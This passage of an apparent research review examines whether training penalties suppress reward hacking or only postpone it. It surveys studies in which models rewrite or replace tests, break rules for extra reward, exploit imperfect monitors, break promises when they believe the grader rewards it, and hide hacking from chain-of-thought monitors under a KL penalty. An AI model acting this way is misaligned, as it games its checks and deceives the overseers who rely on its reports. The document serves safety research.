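The postponement view predicts this pattern. DPO suppressed a trait, RLVR did nothing to suppress it, and the trait came back and kept growing. But the comparison lacks a control model that skipped DPO. RLVR might have raised the rate just as much in that model, in which case DPO delayed nothing. The trait is also a remark about testing, which isn't misbehavior in itself, and it has no obvious counterpart to the fixed 0.2 that the coding agent earns by cheating.

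Safety can also erode without any reward for misbehavior. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked the smaller Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found that safety-related values increased during SFT but decreased during DPO. They could predict the DPO changes fairly well before any training by comparing the model's internal activations on the preference pairs with directions that represent particular values (the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741). This suggests that designers could check the data for a later stage before training on it, to see whether it is likely to weaken a safe habit unintentionally.

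### Capability training with nothing pushing back

A long training run on capabilities alone shows what develops without safety pressure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines reward-seeking in checkpoints from such a run of OpenAI's o3 model. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking coding agent cheats or works honestly depending on which it thinks the grader will reward.

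Ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. They then gave both copies the same task. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows how much the model's beliefs about the grader matter.

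They put the beliefs into documents instead of the prompt because the claims were false and often implausible, and the model might not have believed them in a prompt. It might also have recognized the prompt as a test and acted on what it thought the evaluator wanted.

In one coding task, the model had made its supervisor a promise that it could not keep if it finished the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

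| o3 checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading documents saying that the grader rewards task completion as it had before reading any documents. The other set of documents made it more honest than the early checkpoint ever was. More reinforcement learning therefore made honesty depend much more on what the model expected to be rewarded. The early checkpoint's rates call for some caution because both sets of documents lowered its promise-breaking well below the starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about promises made honesty more salient in general.

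They found the same trend in harmless matters of coding style. The documents said, for example, that the grader prefers list comprehensions while another authority prefers for-loops, which are two ways of writing a loop. OpenAI explains in its account of the study that a single set of documents might only make one style more salient, so each set had to contrast the grader's preference with another authority's. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style features, the model's preference for the grader's style rose over the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the o3 checkpoints come from one run.

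This run tests only the second half of a fading penalty, the period after the penalty is gone. The model had no earlier safety training, so the run shows an unwanted trait growing without safety pressure rather than an old one returning after a penalty ends. It still bears on the dispute because it suggests a way for misbehavior to return that the arithmetic of rare samples leaves out.

That arithmetic assumes an agent relearns cheating only by cheating and being rewarded for it. But the documents produced a 78-point difference between the two late copies without either being rewarded for breaking a promise. If a penalty works by teaching the model that its grader punishes cheating, evidence that the grader has stopped doing so might bring cheating back in one step, even if no attempt in the last million contained a cheat. A comment in a test script could be enough. This is a conjecture,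 and fine-tuning on a large set of documents is a stronger intervention than a stray comment. Højmark and colleagues do raise the underlying worry that training against bad behavior may change a model's beliefs about what gets rewarded in particular settings without changing its preferences.

They also measured models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A coding agent that relearns cheating after its penalty ends may therefore also shift further toward its grader's preferences.

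### The attempt on Olmo 3

The o3 result did not replicate on Olmo 3, the only open model on which an outsider has tried it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the procedure during an AI safety course, comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji published the code, the documents and every evaluation output, so others can check whether the method was at fault.

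The single negative result on Olmo 3 is evidence against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the result on o3, which rests on many evaluations and a clear difference between early and late checkpoints. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform, or may have offered too few chances to gain by pleasing a grader. The prediction about varied training would fit that explanation, but nobody has tested it on Olmo.

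In the two Olmo results, RLVR made the 32-billion-parameter model write more about being tested, but vigji found no matching growth in sensitivity to the grader. So the return of one suppressed trait doesn't mean the others will return too. Each trait has its own starting share and its own advantage under the new reward, and a designer has to measure both.

### A penalty on everything the agent did along the way

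The experiments closest to the coding agent's situation are in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), which used Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. In one task, the agent completes jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of requests. More requests produce more genuine work, so the agent earns more by exceeding the limit. Shen kept only tasks in which the agent could reach the basic goal within the rules but could earn more by breaking them than was possible while obeying them.

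Shen then trained the model with GRPO, using either the task reward alone or the task reward minus 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the attempt. This history penalty applies even if the agent later repairs the damage, for instance by publishing a result with outdated evidence and then renewing the evidence. With the penalty, following the rules is the best policy whenever breaking them gains less than 1. Except in the last row, the table gives results from 48 attempts under restricted permission.

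| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With history penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without any violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and earned more than any obedient agent could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Genuine work done (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Genuine work when the rules allow more requests | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

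Every attempt in all three columns reached the minimum goal, so the columns differ only in how the agents reached it. The penalized agent was not just avoiding requests, because when Shen raised the allowance, it used the extra ones and did almost as much work as the agent trained on the task reward alone.

The learned restraint carried over to situations that training hadn't included. In a version called Workshop, Shen changed the names, documents and tool descriptions but kept the mechanics and permissions. The penalized agent again had fewer profitable violations than either of the others, and did more authorized work than the untrained model. In a harder variant, the agent had to release a product whose owner revised the rules for evidence partway through. On 32 such tasks, the agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, against 53.1 percent for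 the agent trained without it. In another variant, where receiving an approval created new obligations, the figures were 62.5 and 27.1 percent.

That is good evidence that a penalty can teach something broader than a list of forbidden acts, but much weaker evidence about fading the penalty out, because the penalized agents in these comparisons were no longer training.

Other results in the same study suggest that later training could teach the exploit even if only a minority of tasks rewarded it, though more slowly. Shen trained some agents on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations. Early in training, their rate of profitable violations on the request task was 18.8 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for agents trained only on tasks that rewarded violations. After 128 updates, the rate for agents trained on the mixture had reached 97.9 percent.

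Violations also appeared on tasks where the model had originally shown none. This is only weak evidence against the view that rare behaviors stay rare, because the sample was small. One group had nine cases with 36 attempts, all clean, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8 percent. The model may already have been breaking the rules on these tasks, but too rarely to show up in so few attempts.

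The same limit applies to the encouraging zero in the table. No profitable violations in 48 attempts is compatible with any rate up to about 6 percent. By the Beam formula, an agent with a 6 percent rate would reach 50 percent after only about twice as many updates as the untrained model, which started at 12.5 percent. An agent with a rate of one in a million would need roughly 100,000 times as many updates as the untrained model. The published figure is consistent with both rates, so it doesn't show whether training fixed the misbehavior or only postponed it.

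Later training could also build on the remaining 8.3 percent of attempts with some violation. Going a few requests over the limit might not earn more than the best obedient plan, but it can earn more than what the agent usually does, so training without the penalty would reinforce it. Since each extra request adds a little more work, the agent could then move to larger violations in small steps. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, partial credit similarly let a model relearn most of a suppressed math solution.

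Shen also tried the two rewards in the opposite order. When an agent had already learned to break the rules, further training with the penalty led to fewer profitable violations than further training without it, but did not eliminate them. Preventing the habit in a fresh model seems to have been easier than breaking it afterward. If a designer fades a penalty and restores it when cheating returns, the second penalty may therefore have to last longer than the first.

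### Safety under hostile prompts and in new settings

The strongest claims that trained safety lasts come from tests that put pressure on a finished model. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. They report that the model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

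Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried the same in *Beneficial Trait RL* with open models and their own training data, since OpenAI's data is not public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on held-out areas and alignment benchmarks, and better resisted prompts to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, gave much weaker results. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

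A hostile prompt and a later training stage are very different tests. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the safe behavior is still there once the prompt is removed, whereas training on a reward that favors misbehavior changes the weights with every batch. A model could resist every persona in Samyani and Jozdien's test and still drift toward misbehavior within a few hundred updates. Robustness to prompts is perhaps more relevant to the period after training, when the penalty is gone but nothing is training the model to cheat.

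Evidence on anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from secretly working against their developers, has a similar gap. OpenAI and Apollo Research stress-tested a version of this training in 2025. According to Højmark and colleagues, it generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Since that awareness seems to grow during capability training, at least in o3, safety training applied late in a run might generalize less well than safety training applied early. But early safety training has to survive all the training that follows, and this finding doesn't show whether it would.

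Outside researchers may soon be able to observe whether safety training survives later stages of a real training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing models during training, evaluation and internal use. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Observing a commercial run can show that a trait returned after a particular stage, but usually not why, because a company is unlikely to repeat the run without that stage.

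### The missing experiment

A small laboratory could do better on this point than a large one, because it can afford the repeats. Shen's request task already has most of the parts. It has a known incentive, an automatic record of violations, and a 4-billion-parameter model that learns the violation within 128 updates when nothing stops it. The experiment would start several copies of that model from the same checkpoint:

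- one trained on the task reward alone
- one trained with the history penalty throughout
- one that loses the penalty all at once after a set number of updates
- one whose penalty fades gradually, with the same total weight

The last two copies would then continue training on the task reward for many times as long as the 128 updates. Comparing them with the unpenalized copy over several repeats would show whether the penalty had fixed the violations or only postponed them.

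The researchers should also measure the violation rate when the penalty ends, using far more than 48 attempts. They would need about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Removing the penalty at several levels of suppression would test the Beam formula directly. If the formula holds, the time violations take to return should be inversely proportional to their rate when the penalty was removed.

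The researchers could use another copy of the model to test whether knowledge alone brings the behavior back. After the penalized training, they would fine-tune this copy, without any reward, on documents stating that the grader no longer checks for violations, as Højmark and colleagues did with promises. They would fine-tune a second copy on matching documents stating that the checks continue. If only the first copy starts breaking the rules, its restraint depended on the grader, and the model would not have been safe however rare violations had become in the training samples.

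## Does a penalty remove misbehavior or change how it shows?

How often an agent still misbehaves when a penalty ends has a large effect on what happens next, but designers rarely observe that rate directly. They see how often a monitor raises a flag:

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose a coding agent cheats in 20 percent of attempts, and the monitor catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts. The monitor then flags 22 percent of all attempts. If the agent starts cheating half as often, the flag rate falls to 13.5 percent. If it cheats as often as before but the monitor catches only 45 percent of cheats, the flag rate falls to 13 percent. A designer looking only at the flags could not tell these two cases apart, and the penalty falls by about the same amount in both.

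### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The prompt named the function that runs the tests, and if a response defined its own function with that name, it replaced the real tests. The prompt did not point out this loophole, and no earlier training had taught the model to use it.

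Each setup had ten runs, each with the problems in a different order. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if correct solutions nearly disappeared. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

They then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a much larger language model acting as a judge. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations. On sample responses collected beforehand, the judge was right 86 percent of the time and the probe 76 percent. In most of the penalized runs the model still hacked, and in some it learned to exploit the monitors' flaws.

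For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were correct except for random errors in 10 or 30 percent of cases. These suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even those that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well its penalty will work.

How much random error such a penalty can tolerate depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If the monitor is wrong in a share e of cases, a hack earns 0.5 + 3e on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − 3e. Honest work therefore earns more only if e is less than half of s. With an honest success rate of 35 percent, the monitor must be right more than 82.5 percent of the time. At the 20 percent where these models started, it must be right more than 90 percent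 of the time.

Easier problems raise s, and they did reduce hacking. When Wong and colleagues replaced the training problems with ones the model could already solve about half the time, only six of ten unmonitored runs hacked. Extending training on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps made little difference. Four runs stayed clean without a penalty, so a designer who had penalized one of them might have wrongly credited the penalty.

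The benchmark first appeared in 2025 with preliminary results. Its 2026 conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. It also warned about imperfect monitors and variation between runs, and the later ten-run comparisons support that warning.

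Penalties can still reduce the behavior itself. In a second environment, Qwen3-4B answered patients' questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A judge penalty with a more sensitive threshold, a stronger judge and easier questions cut this agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the partial credit. Wong and colleagues measured the drop with the environment's own labels instead of the monitor's flags, so it is good evidence of a real reduction.

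### Deleting the hacks, or permitting them

Designers can also screen out flagged attempts so that the model learns nothing from them. Wong and colleagues tried this with perfect labels, which removed every hack from the training signal, but four of ten runs still ended up hacking.

A response was labeled a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward. The model therefore replaced tests more and more often, which produced hacks on harder problems. A penalty gives a caught hack less reward than an honest success, so training can make the hack less likely, whereas screening removes the hack from the data, so the model learns nothing from it.

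Inoculation prompting uses a training prompt that permits or even requests the hack, in the hope that the model will not hack once the prompt is removed. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, hacking fell below 20 percent sooner with such prompts than with penalties. But with the prompts, the model's rate of real solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered, while with penalties it recovered and kept improving.

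Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six prompts, some of which forbade hacks while others invited them. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest under the inviting ones. A high hacking rate during training does not count as a failure of this method, so designers have to measure hacking again without the prompt.

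### A KL penalty that makes the reasoning less open

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of cheating. Golechha and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute noticed that a KL penalty might make this monitoring less reliable. They trained four open models on programming problems with known loopholes, using KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The prompt described three hacks and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most of these weights. In two pairs of runs, the model with the larger weight more often hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning, but the team declined to draw a conclusion from so few runs.

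In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up by the same three researchers. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model three times with a KL weight of 0.02 and three times without a KL penalty. The problems were so hard that the model could solve fewer than 2 percent of them without hacking. It learned to hack either way. Without the penalty, the model generally discussed the hack in its reasoning, while with the penalty it often described an earnest attempt at the problem and then hacked anyway. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, the reasoning did not match the behavior about 70 percent of the time without the penalty and nearly 100 percent of the time with it.

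The KL penalty made up only 2 to 3 percent of the quantity that training minimized. Given the formula for the KL optimum, it is no surprise that such a small weight did not prevent the hacking. The effect on the reasoning probably has a different cause. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, and these hacks were simple enough that the model could carry them out without writing about them first. Words about hacking are unlikely under the reference model, so leaving them out lowers the penalty without reducing the reward.

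Two variations fit this explanation, which the researchers favor but do not consider proven. Applying the KL penalty to the final code but not the reasoning roughly halved the mismatch. In the other variation, the full penalty stayed but the model lost 0.5 points when its reasoning did not match its behavior, and its reasoning became almost fully faithful. The model still earned 4 points for a successful hack, so the deduction made its hacking easier to see without removing the incentive to hack.

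On separate tests, the models that hacked openly had about three times the misalignment rate of the models that hid their hacking. The KL penalty could have caused this by keeping the models that hid their hacking closer to the original model. But the model trained with both the KL penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning also had a high rate, which suggests that reasoning openly about hacks itself contributes to misalignment. The researchers suspect that a model that reasons its way to a hack absorbs the bad behavior more deeply than one that has memorized the hack. If so, hacking may change the models that are easiest to monitor the most.

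The researchers are unsure how far these findings apply. They don't know whether the leading companies use KL penalties in training. The three hacks they studied were easy and worked on every problem, and larger models' stated reasoning may be more faithful. They also don't know whether rewarding faithful reasoning would have harmful side effects.

None of these experiments faded the KL penalty during a run. But if the penalty's effect on reasoning is reversible, a monitor that reads reasoning could detect less hacking when the penalty is introduced and more when it fades, even if the model hacks equally often throughout.

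### Lowering the reward for shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) base their penalty on the network's activations, using a method called Advantage Modification. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other described pursuing the measure's purpose. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction.

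During training, the program scores each attempt along this direction and compares it with other attempts in its group. If an attempt is z standard deviations above the group's average, the program multiplies its reward by

1 − α × σ(z)

where α sets the strength and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. Attempts below the average keep their full reward.

Wu and Tang tested this on LeetCode problems, with models that could rewrite the tests. The table shows the percentage of responses to new problems that contained a hack when the loophole was still open.

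| Model | No intervention | Penalty from a judge | Advantage Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 31.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | not tested | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | not tested | 16.0 |

The method also preserved some honest ability. With the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0 percent of the problems after training with Advantage Modification, compared with 1.2 percent after training with no intervention. These are large improvements, but Phi-4-mini still hacked 24.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent when it never had access to the tests during training. At that rate, it would still produce many hacks for later training to reinforce if the penalty were gone.

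The penalty strength α has to be large enough to reverse the incentive to hack. Raising it from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before the penalty. If it scores one standard deviation above average, its reward falls to about 0.94 when α is 1 and about −1.6 when α is 2. An honest failure that compiles earns 0.5, so hacking is still the better option of the two when α is 1.

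At that strength, the penalty equals or exceeds the reward for every attempt with an above-average score, even in a group with no cheating. A designer therefore can't use the size of the penalty to judge how much cheating remains.

Wu and Tang's results call for caution because they include no measure of variation between runs, which was considerable in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Wu and Tang also say they take the score from the end of the prompt, but all attempts at one task share the same prompt and would get identical scores, so the program presumably uses the response instead.

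### Hacking that falls without a penalty

Wu and Tang also found that hacking can decline and return without any intervention. In roughly the first 10 training steps, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed some of the checks they wrote. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

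A designer who starts fading a penalty when hacking declines could easily mistake a temporary decline for a fix. The models returned to hacking because honest work earned too little reward. Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while the weaker Llama model still returned to hacking.

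Golechha and colleagues saw a longer version of this in several runs. In one, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it later learned to hack again more robustly. They have no explanation for the collapse.

### What to measure before the fade

*IR³* (2026) describes a penalty multiplier that decreases when estimated hacking is below a ceiling. Like other multipliers that adjust to measured misbehavior, it depends on the estimate staying accurate while the penalty trains the model to lower that estimate.

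A falling flag rate can be badly misleading, as one of Wong and colleagues' runs shows. The model never hacked during the run, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60 percent of responses at the start and almost none by the end. Over the same run, its recall on a stored set of known hacks fell from 89 to 48 percent. A designer who saw only the flag rate might have concluded that the penalty had worked. If the model had then started hacking, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

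Designers should therefore retest the monitor on known hacks, including recent kinds, just before the fade. If the monitor reads activations, the test should use the current network. In a third environment, where the model wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts, a probe caught 68 percent of the test examples but only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged in training.

They also need an estimate of p that doesn't come from the monitor used for the penalty. For code, they can leave the loophole open, so that an agent that would still cheat has the chance, and run hidden tests that the agent can't alter. Using another judge is less reliable. Training against one judge cut that judge's accuracy by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell by 30 to 34 percent.

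The check should count attempts to tamper with the tests even when the solution is correct, since those attempts led to hacking in the screened runs. It should also record how often honest work succeeds, because a model can have a hacking rate of zero without having learned to work honestly. This happened in 12 of the 670 runs in Wong and colleagues' study, where the model's answers degenerated, most often into short programs that made no attempt at the problem.

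A more direct test is to copy the network, remove the penalty from the copy, and continue training it for as long as the designers plan to train the original. The test needs several trials because runs vary so much. If 40 percent of runs would return to cheating, a single trial has a 60 percent chance of looking safe, and three trials have a 22 percent chance of all looking safe. With ten trials, the chance is below 1 percent. In Wong and colleagues' environment, where a full run takes 8 to 12 hours on one GPU, ten trials of that length would take about 100 GPU-hours.
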